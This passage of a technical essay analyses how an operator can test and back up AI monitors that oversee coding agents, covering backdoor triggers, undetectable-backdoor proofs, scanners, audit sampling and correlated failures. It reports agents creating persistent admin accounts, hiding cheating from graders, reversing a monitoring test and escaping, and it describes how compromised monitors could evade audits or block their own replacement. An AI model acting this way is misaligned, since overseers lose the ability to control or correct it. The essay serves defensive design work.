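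People also check less when they trust a monitor. Suppose the invented company's engineers used to review 20% of the agents' changes at random, and now review only 2% of those the monitor approves. An attacker needs ten malicious changes to go through. At the 20% rate, the engineers had a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance of reviewing at least one of them, or about 89%. If a backdoored monitor approves all ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

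These percentages are illustrative, but they show how a compromised monitor can be worse than no monitor before anyone discovers the problem. This does not affect *m*, which covers only the days after discovery, but it can delay discovery. Engineers could prevent this by continuing to review 20% of the changes, but they would then save less time, and saving time was the reason for buying the monitor.

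### Persistence and exemption from inspection

LoJack, formerly Computrace, is an anti-theft program from Absolute Software that lets a stolen laptop report its location. A thief may wipe or replace the laptop's disk, so Absolute Software put part of the program in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer before Windows loads. This part restored the rest of the program whenever the computer started. Many laptop makers shipped their machines with it, ready for the owner to activate.

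Researchers at Core Security Technologies warned in 2009 that an attacker could redirect the program's communications. Five years later, researchers at the security company Kaspersky demonstrated that attackers could hijack it remotely, as described in *Good Software Can Go Bad* (2014). The program did not have to verify the server that sent its instructions. Kaspersky found it running on computers whose owners said they had never activated it, and estimated that it might be active on more than two million machines. Kaspersky had no proof that anyone had used the program for an attack. Absolute Software disputed Kaspersky's claims in a statement that Paganini published in *FAQ on Absolute Computrace case* (2014).

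Computrace looked like malicious software because it resisted analysis, altered system files and ran inside other programs. Kaspersky cites reports that Microsoft once classified it as malicious and later withdrew the classification. By 2014 most antivirus makers had added it to their lists of approved software. This made sense for a legitimate product that would otherwise have caused constant false alarms, but it also meant that the tools most likely to notice a hijacked copy were set to ignore it.

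Attackers later exploited this. *LoJax* (2018), a report by another security company, ESET, describes hijacked copies of an older version of LoJack that had been circulating since at least early 2017, about eight years after the original warning. A hacking group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear used them against a few organisations, mostly government bodies, in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. The group had changed only a few dozen bytes, mainly to make the program take instructions from the group's server. Many antivirus products treated LoJack as safe, so they were less likely to flag the copies.

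The hijacked copies of LoJack lacked its persistence and would not survive a reinstallation of Windows, so altering the program gave the group only its trusted status. For persistence, the group built its own firmware component, which imitated LoJack's design and could survive both reinstallation and a new disk. The component needed a machine with weak or badly configured firmware protection, and ESET confirmed that the attackers had installed it on at least one computer. Absolute Software said in May 2018 that the flaws researchers had described did not affect recent versions of its program.

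An operator will face a similar choice with an AI monitor. A monitor that reads every agent's files and stops their processes may set off the company's other security tools, and the easiest fix is to exempt it from them. The exemption should cover only exact copies that the operator has approved and signed, since an exemption for anything that resembles the monitor would also cover a version with a few dozen altered bytes. Even this narrow exemption doesn't help if the approved model already contains a backdoor.

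### A removal password that stopped the defender

In 2024 Shmuel Cohen, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, turned Cortex XDR, an EDR product from Palo Alto Networks, into a hostile tool. Cortex XDR protects its files against tampering and requires an administrator's password for removal. SecurityWeek's *Research Shows How Attackers Can Abuse EDR Security Products* reports that Cohen got around the tamper protection and ran his own code inside the product. The code had some of the highest privileges on the machine, and the product did not detect it.

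Cohen could also change the password check to accept every password or reject every password. If it rejected them all, an administrator could not use the password to remove the program while it was disconnected from the company's management server. The removal protection would then still have blocked someone trying to clean the machine, even though the tamper protection had failed to keep Cohen out.

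The vendor, Palo Alto Networks, gives a more reassuring assessment in *Proof of Concept (PoC) Bypasses Protection Modules in Cortex XDR Agent* (2024). It says that a practical attack would require administrator rights, that it knows of no malicious use, and that it does not regard the issue as a product vulnerability. Someone with administrator rights can already do a great deal of damage, so the product would mainly have given an attacker better concealment and a program that was hard to remove. Both would still help an attacker who wanted to keep access for months.

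Palo Alto Networks responded with an automatic update that detects and blocks Cohen's technique on Windows. Its bulletin does not mention redesigning the removal password. One old version, 5.0, will get no update because it lacks the module needed to detect the technique. An attacker who has already cut the program off from its server may also be able to keep the update from reaching the machine. An operator should therefore have a way to remove a monitor without relying on its password check or its connection to the vendor.

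Cohen recommends that security companies guard their detection logic closely, and encrypt and digitally sign the files that contain it. A signature lets engineers detect changes to the files without hiding the contents from them. Encryption makes it harder for an attacker to find gaps in the rules, but it can also prevent the customer from examining them. If the maker of an AI monitor keeps its model and rules secret even from the operator, the people most likely to notice that the monitor has been compromised can't inspect it. The maker could instead give named inspectors read-only access to the entire system.

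### False alarms and false accusations

A compromised monitor can hide real problems among false alerts, as well as let bad actions through. Suppose the invented company's monitor normally reports five real problems a day, and its staff can investigate 20 alerts a day. An attacker makes the monitor add 95 convincing false alerts. If the staff pick 20 of the 100 alerts at random, they will investigate an average of only one of the five real problems, although the monitor's records will still show that it reported all five.

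A compromised monitor can also block legitimate work, including work that would expose it. If an engineer suspects a backdoor and prepares to replace the monitor's model, the monitor can block the change as an attempt to disable monitoring. An uncompromised monitor should also block the change if it is unauthorised, so the block alone doesn't prove that the monitor is compromised. If the engineer has no other way to make the change, a compromised monitor can prevent its own replacement.

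The EDR misuse that Alachkar and colleagues studied had similar effects. The hostile system could register its own protection software as the computer's default, which impaired the existing defences. It could also cut the computer off from the network, a standard defensive measure for suspicious computers, and so block the channels the company would normally use to watch and repair the machine.

A compromised monitor may also falsely accuse honest ones. If the invented company installs a second monitor, the compromised one can report that the new monitor approved malicious code and supply a false log as proof. If the company acts on this report, it will remove the honest monitor and keep the compromised one. The compromised monitor might also vouch for another compromised monitor. To settle a dispute, the operator needs evidence that neither monitor produced or could have altered, such as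 an original copy of the code stored elsewhere.

These tactics risk exposing the compromise. Every false alarm gives engineers something to check, and halting all the company's machines would reveal the compromise immediately. An attacker who wants to steal code quietly will therefore use false alarms sparingly, but one who wants to shut the company down, or who expects to lose access soon, has no such reason to hold back.

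### Backdoors and misaligned goals

The owner of a backdoor has to put the trigger in something the monitor will read, perhaps code that an agent will submit, and each use may leave a record. If the owner loses interest or access, the backdoor may never cause harm, although anyone else who discovers the trigger can use it.

If engineers have identified the trigger, they can block any input that contains it and keep the monitor running while they prepare a replacement. Cutting off the owner's access to the company's systems also helps. However, the engineers can't be sure the attacker planted only one trigger.

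A monitor with misaligned goals can be dangerous without an attacker. The monitor that learned to avoid complaints, for example, would approve dangerous work even if nobody meant to exploit this. Engineers can't fix the problem by blocking a trigger or shutting out an attacker. Testing may miss both backdoors and misaligned goals, but a goal that affects everyday verdicts at least leaves a pattern for engineers to look for.

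A misaligned monitor may also try to stay in place, even if survival is not one of its goals. If its goal is to avoid complaints and a replacement would not do that, preventing the replacement serves the goal. The monitor might report that its successor failed a test, or flag the keyholders' request to remove it as an attack. A backdoored monitor has no such motive, but whoever controls the backdoor could use the trigger to make it do the same things.

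There is little direct evidence of monitors behaving this way. In July, some of OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts that gave them lasting access, but OpenAI attributes this to their attempts to complete the tests. In training, the models also sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Palisade Research's shutdown tests are closer to this case, but they also involved models doing ordinary tasks. A designer should allow for a monitor that resists replacement without assuming that every misaligned monitor will.

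The two kinds of compromise can also occur together, because a backdoor may belong to an AI system. Bowers and colleagues write that a misaligned AI or a human insider could poison a classifier's training data. If the invented company has its coding agents write and label the monitor's training examples, the agents can influence which of their own actions the monitor will later overlook. The company therefore has to keep the agents away from the monitor's training data as well as the finished monitor.

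## Testing the monitor before protecting it and checking it afterwards

Before the protections take effect, an operator can reject a monitor by not installing it. Afterwards, removing it may require three keyholders, a regulator's exemption and a halt to the agents' work. Tests are therefore most useful just before the protections take effect, when rejecting the monitor is still easy enough to justify on weak evidence, such as an alarm that is probably false.

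A trial prolongs the period when the monitor is easy to replace. For three months, the invented company could let its monitor read the agents' actions and record verdicts while engineers continue to approve the work. The monitor would have no credentials for halting machines, and no software release would depend on it, so engineers could replace it in an afternoon. They would also collect its verdicts on real work to compare with the monitor's later behaviour.

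Test results apply only to the version tested. Engineers should keep an exact copy of that version and record its hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. They should also run the same tests on every update before it reaches the protected system. Otherwise an attacker could supply a harmless monitor for testing and later replace it with a compromised one.

### What a clean test run shows

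Suppose engineers pick *N* past actions at random, establish the right verdict on each, and find that the monitor made no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. After 3,000 tests with no mistakes, the bound is 0.1%, so a monitor that checks 10,000 actions a day could still make ten mistakes a day.

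Testers need a separate bound for harmful actions. If only 30 of the 3,000 actions were harmful, the monitor could still be missing about 10% of harmful actions, since 3/30 is 10%. Real harmful actions are rare, so testers usually have to write additional examples, and the bound then holds only for harmful actions like the ones they wrote.

Neither figure covers an input that an attacker chooses. If the trigger is a random string of 20 digits and upper- or lowercase letters, there are 62²⁰ possibilities, or about 7 × 10³⁵. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ years. The engineers therefore have practically no chance of finding the trigger through random tests, whether they run 3,000 or 3 billion.

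Finding a backdoor may be easier than this count suggests, because inputs other than the exact trigger can set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words also produced harmful responses in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested triggers made of ordinary words on 5,000 general queries. One-word triggers fired by accident on about 1% of the queries, and five-word triggers on about 0.1%. At 0.1%, 3,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of setting off the backdoor at least once. However, a trigger made of random characters might never fire by accident, and testers would have to notice when a backdoor did fire.

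Testers could easily miss a backdoor in the monitor if they looked only at its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that gives the user the same reply whether or not its trigger is present, but also sends credentials to an attacker when it is. A monitor with a similar backdoor could reach the right verdict on every test while sending the code it had read to an attacker. Testers should therefore record the monitor's network connections, file access and use of other programs along with its verdicts.

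### Triggers that depend on the date or the length of the input

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration that a model can behave well in tests and badly later. It describes models trained to produce harmful text in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt, a behaviour that survived safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. Also in 2024, Price and colleagues built backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training period. A monitor with this kind of trigger could pass every test in March and fail in September, even if nobody had altered it.

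More recently, researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo made a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that as few as 90 poisoned examples could plant it. Each input looks normal, so a filter has no odd string to catch. In one demonstration, once the conversation passed 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, the model tried to email it out in 75% of trials. The researchers tried three existing defences, which either failed or caught the attack by accident.

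They also found that varying the length of an input while keeping its meaning the same can expose it. Testers can vary other circumstances too, for example by submitting the same dangerous code change with a different date, in a longer file or under another team's name. If the verdict changes, something irrelevant is influencing the monitor. This method works only for circumstances that testers think to vary.

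### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better tests cannot solve the problem in general. They consider a supplier who trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can slightly change any input to get whatever verdict they want.

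Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The supplier adds a signature check to a finished classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's verdict. Otherwise, the classifier works as usual. In a company's code, the signature might look like a random identifier.

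A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find one on which the altered classifier behaves differently. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even reading the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would not let a tester find a triggering input. But the weights might reveal that the model contains a signature check, because the construction does not hide it. An engineer who found the check could use it to recognise and block signed inputs.

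The second construction also withstands inspection of the weights, though the proof covers only much simpler models, which have a single hidden layer of randomly chosen weights. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the resulting model from a clean one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Modern AI monitors have many layers and go through much more training after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that training. Anyone who has seen one triggered input can also trigger the backdoor on other inputs, which is a weakness for the attacker.

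Retraining may not remove the signature-based backdoor. The paper shows how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. An engineer would at least notice that retraining had no effect.

These results mean that no test can certify every model from an untrusted supplier. They don't show how likely a particular monitor is to have such a backdoor, but the operator can't rule one out even if nobody planted it.

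### Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

An operator might neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers, so that an attacker's small change to the input no longer affects the result. The operator has to know roughly how large that change can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. The method is also hard to apply to code, where changing a few characters at random can change what the program does.

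*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it or looking inside the model. The method uses random self-reducibility, which means that the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random ones. Suppose a model should multiply any number by 3, but somebody has planted a wrong answer for 7. The user can avoid giving the model this trigger by picking a random number, say 25, asking about 32 (7 + 25) and 25, and subtracting the answers: 96 − 75 = 21.

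This method depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. Multiplication has one, but no comparable pattern is known for whether a piece of code is safe. An operator could use the method if part of the monitor's job were a calculation with such a pattern, but it would not protect the monitor's general judgements about code.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines when defence against backdoors is possible, assuming the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning those functions from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for functions complex enough that their workings can be hidden. Large neural networks can in principle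 represent such functions, but this doesn't establish whether ordinary training ever produces them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives defenders more hope when the attacker can only poison the training data. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model has to learn it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with the easier kind, and neither did better than chance with the harder kind.

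The defender still needs those examples, but may have none before an incident. Kaneko's result is also only about recovering the rule, so it does not show that a defender can tell whether a model has a backdoor. It is most useful to an operator after an attack, when engineers have collected inputs that made the monitor misbehave and want to know what other inputs would do the same.

The result does not cover someone who edits the finished weights or tampers with the randomness in training, as a dishonest supplier could. The operator can reduce that risk by training the monitor in-house, or by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take considerably more computation than the training alone. The proofs also help only if the operator can specify the procedure, and an operator who is paying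 for the supplier's expertise often can't.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

A scanner checks a model for signs of a backdoor without being told the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code in varying ways, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

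Only 13 clean models were tested, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and a monitor built on a leading commercial model is probably bigger. An operator that rents such a model may not have the access needed to scan it.

Suppose a newly delivered monitor has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never flags a clean model, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.25%. But an attacker may choose a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't detect. If half of the likely backdoors are undetectable, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 1.1%.

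An alarm is also hard to interpret. If the false-alarm rate is 21%, an alarm about this monitor has roughly an 8% chance of being right. Before installation, the operator can reject the monitor anyway and lose perhaps a few weeks. Once the monitor is protected, few keyholders would agree to remove it for an 8% chance that it is compromised, although the danger is the same.

Other methods detect the trigger's effect when the trigger appears. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, and guessing would give 50%. The probes worked even when their training examples did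 not contain the trigger. An operator could attach a probe to the monitor, though that adds another component to protect and test.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but it relied on knowledge of the triggers that an operator would not have. It also found that the internal features that best detect a trigger do not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, so switching those features off may leave the backdoor working.

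The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) needs less information but gives a vaguer answer. For a model whose trigger contains the word "DEPLOYMENT", it produced phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. The phrases could still help an engineer decide where to search.

The evidence for some detectors is limited. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested its method on one model, using 20 normal responses and 20 triggered ones. A detector that raises no false alarms on 20 normal responses could still raise them on 14% of all normal responses.

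Engineers can also try to train a backdoor out of the monitor without finding the trigger. Ordinary retraining is unreliable. The length-based backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, but notes that neither scanning nor removal is guaranteed to work in general.

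### Confirming that the monitor runs

Once the monitor is in service, the operator has to check that it receives all the work it is meant to check. In 2026, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week review in July and August, in which the reviewers had access to OpenAI's code and staff. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, the reviewers estimated that the system could have monitored only about 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

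OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers had not verified this. They advised OpenAI to test the system again periodically and to confirm that monitoring is taking place. The confirmation is needed because a monitor could pass every test of its judgement even if a quarter of the agents' work never reached it.

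The operator can check coverage by comparing counts from independent systems. If the release system shows 412 releases in a month and the monitor's log shows 397 approvals, 15 releases went out without approval. The release count has to come from a system that neither the monitor nor the agents can edit.

### Planted test cases

Engineers can also insert simulated harmful actions into the normal flow of work to see whether the monitor catches them. For instance, they might submit code that sends a dummy password to an address the company controls. If the monitor approves the code, the engineers have found a gap without exposing a real password. Such tests quickly show whether a monitor has stopped working, its alerts no longer reach anyone, or it has a general blind spot.

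They can also reveal misaligned goals that affect everyday verdicts. Suppose the company suspects that its monitor approves dangerous work from teams that complain. Engineers plant 50 dangerous changes under the name of a team that complains often and 50 equivalent ones under the name of a team that rarely does. If the monitor blocks 35 of the first group and 48 of the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

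The agents must not have access to the tests or their expected answers. On 6 October, an agent reversed a monitoring test that it could access. The monitor should not have access to the tests either, because it could then learn which cases to get right.

A capable model may recognise a planted case anyway. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The effect is hard to predict. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. But these models were agents doing ordinary work, and a compromised monitor might behave differently. Engineers can make planted cases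 harder to recognise by copying real work and changing only what is needed to make it harmful.

Past incidents can also supply test cases. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face with its new monitors running. According to Business Today, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, after it knew what had happened, and nobody has published an independent check. In a real case in September, the new monitors flagged an agent's route to the internet within 15 minutes.

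Planted cases and replays can't reveal a secret trigger unless one of them happens to contain it. If an operator plants 1,000 cases and the monitor catches every one, the operator has good evidence that it catches those kinds of harm, but almost no evidence about how it responds to a string known only to an attacker.

### Recomputing decisions from outside records

Anyone can recompute the Unfireable Safety Kernel's decisions from its signed log, but an AI monitor needs a weaker form of this check. Engineers run the copy they tested before installation on a separate machine with the same settings, and give it inputs that the installed monitor has already judged. If its verdicts differ from the monitor's by more than the model's normal variation, somebody may have altered the running model or the code around it.

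The inputs for the check should come from the code repository or the network gateway. If they came from the monitor's own log, a compromised monitor could record a harmless version of a malicious change and an honest-looking verdict on it. Even with accurate inputs, the check does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the stored copy.

Engineers can also compare verdicts with what happened later. If investigators trace a leak to a change that the monitor approved, they should rerun the change through the stored copy of the monitor, removing parts of the change until the verdict flips. This may show which part led to the approval. Gateway records of the monitor's network traffic could reveal a backdoor that leaks code without changing the verdicts.

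### Random audits

Planted cases test for the kinds of harm engineers have thought of. A random audit can find other kinds, because it sends a sample of real work to a reviewer whether or not the monitor flagged it.

OpenAI does something similar in the system described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first of the system's four layers is a set of probes that read an agent's activations. Activity they flag goes to an AI reviewer, which examines the agent's reasoning and use of tools. An investigating agent then reconstructs suspicious cases, and for sensitive work a further automated stage checks them against network records before deciding whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity the probes do not flag also goes to the reviewer. OpenAI does this because it is still assessing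 whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The sampling does not apply to internal Codex traffic or the training runs of OpenAI's most advanced models, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

If the first layer is compromised and never flags anything, each harmful item has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. After 14 harmful items, the chance that the reviewer has received at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. After 59, it is about 95%.

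Reviewers may not recognise a harmful item when they receive it. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports that, in a 2025 benchmark of AI agents that secretly sabotaged their tasks, the best AI reviewer scored 0.87 and human reviewers scored 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column below assumes that reviewers recognise half of the harmful items they receive.

| Share of work audited | Harmful items for a 50% chance that one is reviewed | Harmful items for a 95% chance that one is reviewed | Harmful items for a 95% chance that one is recognised |
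|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 119 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 29 |

An audit therefore works well against an attacker who needs many harmful actions, such as one who steals code every night. An attacker who uses a trigger once has a 95% chance of escaping a 5% audit, and even if the audit selects that action, the review may come too late. The operator can improve the chance of detection by auditing more of the work that could do the most harm. For an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the operator can require a person's approval every time.

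The monitor must not influence which items the audit picks, and the reviewer should not see its verdict, since people tend to check approved work less carefully. The sample should also include blocked work, because otherwise the audit could not reveal that a compromised monitor was obstructing engineers or accusing an honest monitor. OpenAI draws its 5% sample only from activity that the first layer did not flag, which is reasonable when the concern is missed harm.

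### What to conclude when the tests are clean

If every test is clean, the designer can conclude that the monitor makes few ordinary mistakes and probably lacks the kinds of backdoor that the scanner detects well. The designer should then lower the estimated chance of compromise, but not to zero. Suppose that scanning every new version cuts the yearly chance from 2% to 1.1%, the same proportion as in the example above. If removal takes 60 days, the limit on *m* rises from 0.76 to about 1.4. Cutting the removal time to 7 days instead would reduce the delay that protection adds from 59 days to 6. Without any scan, the yearly chance would stay at 2%, but the limit would rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 6) = 7.5. Faster removal would also help against backdoors that no scanner can find.

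The designer also shouldn't give the monitor more power just because its results are good. A record of 3,000 correct verdicts justifies letting it block individual actions, where an ordinary mistake delays somebody by an hour. That record isn't enough to justify a credential that can halt every machine, because an attacker would need only one triggered input to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with sandboxes that isolate the models and safeguards that block actions. Such limits still work if the monitor's clean results were wrong, as long as the monitor cannot switch them off.

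## Choosing how many monitors to have and how different they should be

A monitor can pass its tests and still be compromised, so an operator may want others that would still work. Suppose the invented company runs three monitors, and each has a 2% chance of becoming compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. With one monitor the chance is 20,000 in a million, so adding two more seems to make it 2,500 times less likely that the company has no working monitor.

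### What a shared cause does to the figures

Reliability engineers correct this kind of estimate with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of failures, β, comes from causes that affect every component at once, and that the rest affect each component independently. If each of *n* monitors has a yearly chance *p* of compromise, the chance that all of them are compromised in a given year is about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

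If β is 10%, the shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The separate causes add 0.018³, about 6 in a million. The total is therefore about 0.2%, about 250 times the figure for independent monitors.

| Share of compromises with a common cause (β) | One monitor | Two monitors | Three monitors | Five monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.0008% | 0.0000003% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
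| 10% | 2% | 0.23% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At a β of 10%, the second monitor removes most of the risk, the third removes a little more, and the fourth and fifth remove almost none. Halving β to 5% would cut the risk with three monitors from 0.2% to 0.1%. A company that already has two monitors should therefore usually spend money on making them more different before buying a third.

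The 10% is illustrative. Engineers can estimate β for pumps or valves from years of failure records, but an operator of AI monitors is unlikely to have such records. The operator can make a rough estimate by dividing the 2% among the points of entry. Suppose the company assigns 0.8% to stolen keys, 0.5% to a hijacked update channel, 0.4% to poisoned training data and 0.3% to the base model. If two monitors have different base models but share keys, updates and data, the chance of a joint compromise is about 1.7%. Giving them separate keyholders lowers it to about 0.9%, and also separating the update channels lowers it to about 0.4%.

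An operator can't check the figure of 8 in a million by observation. To be 95% confident of it, the operator would have to run its three monitors for about 375,000 years without a joint compromise. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that people's lives depend on. They argue that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

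### Programs written separately still fail together

Redundancy works well against hardware wear because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same doesn't automatically hold for software, where the faults are in the design. Engineers hoped to solve this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on.

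Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

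Six of the programs Knight and Leveson tested never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

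About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Working at different universities did not prevent shared faults, since those they had analysed all involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of similar systems also made several of the same mistakes as others.

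Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They also suggest that testing may catch the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If this is true of monitors, testing each monitor before installation lowers its chance of having a flaw, but the flaws that remain are more likely to be shared.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covers one small program and concludes only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless.

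Eckhardt and Lee explained this mathematically with a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of dangerous code changes are hard to judge, and each monitor misses half of these but only 0.1% of the rest. Each monitor misses about 0.6% overall. If the misses were independent, two monitors would both miss about 0.004% of dangerous changes. But a quarter of the hard changes are missed by both, which is 0.25% of all dangerous changes, about 70 times as many. In general, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. It equals the figure for independent misses only if every input is equally hard.

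Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions produced by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Suppose one monitor reads code and struggles with 1% of dangerous changes, while another reads network traffic and struggles with a different 1%. With the same miss rates as before, both miss only about 0.001% of dangerous changes, which is less than if their misses were independent. Two monitors can achieve this only if the designer makes them struggle with different things.

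These models average over ordinary inputs, so they don't cover the trigger of a shared backdoor, on which both monitors would always fail.

### Shared mistakes among AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and each configuration wrote one program from the original specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

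Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different systems. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and his co-authors trace some other faults to an ambiguity in the specification. An operator that gives all its monitors the same written rules runs a similar risk, because one unclear or altered rule can lead them all to make the same mistake.

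Extra versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in every possible set of three and took the majority's answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the failures that only one program in a group had, leaving mistakes that at least two of the three shared.

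Writing a program is different from judging one, but language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

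Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on the first set the difference was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, as more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A difference in supplier is therefore weak evidence that two monitors are different.

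The 60% measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and it describes mistakes rather than compromises, so it is not an estimate of β. A monitor that can only allow or block has just one wrong answer available, so two wrong monitors always agree. The operator needs to know how often the second monitor is wrong when the first one is.

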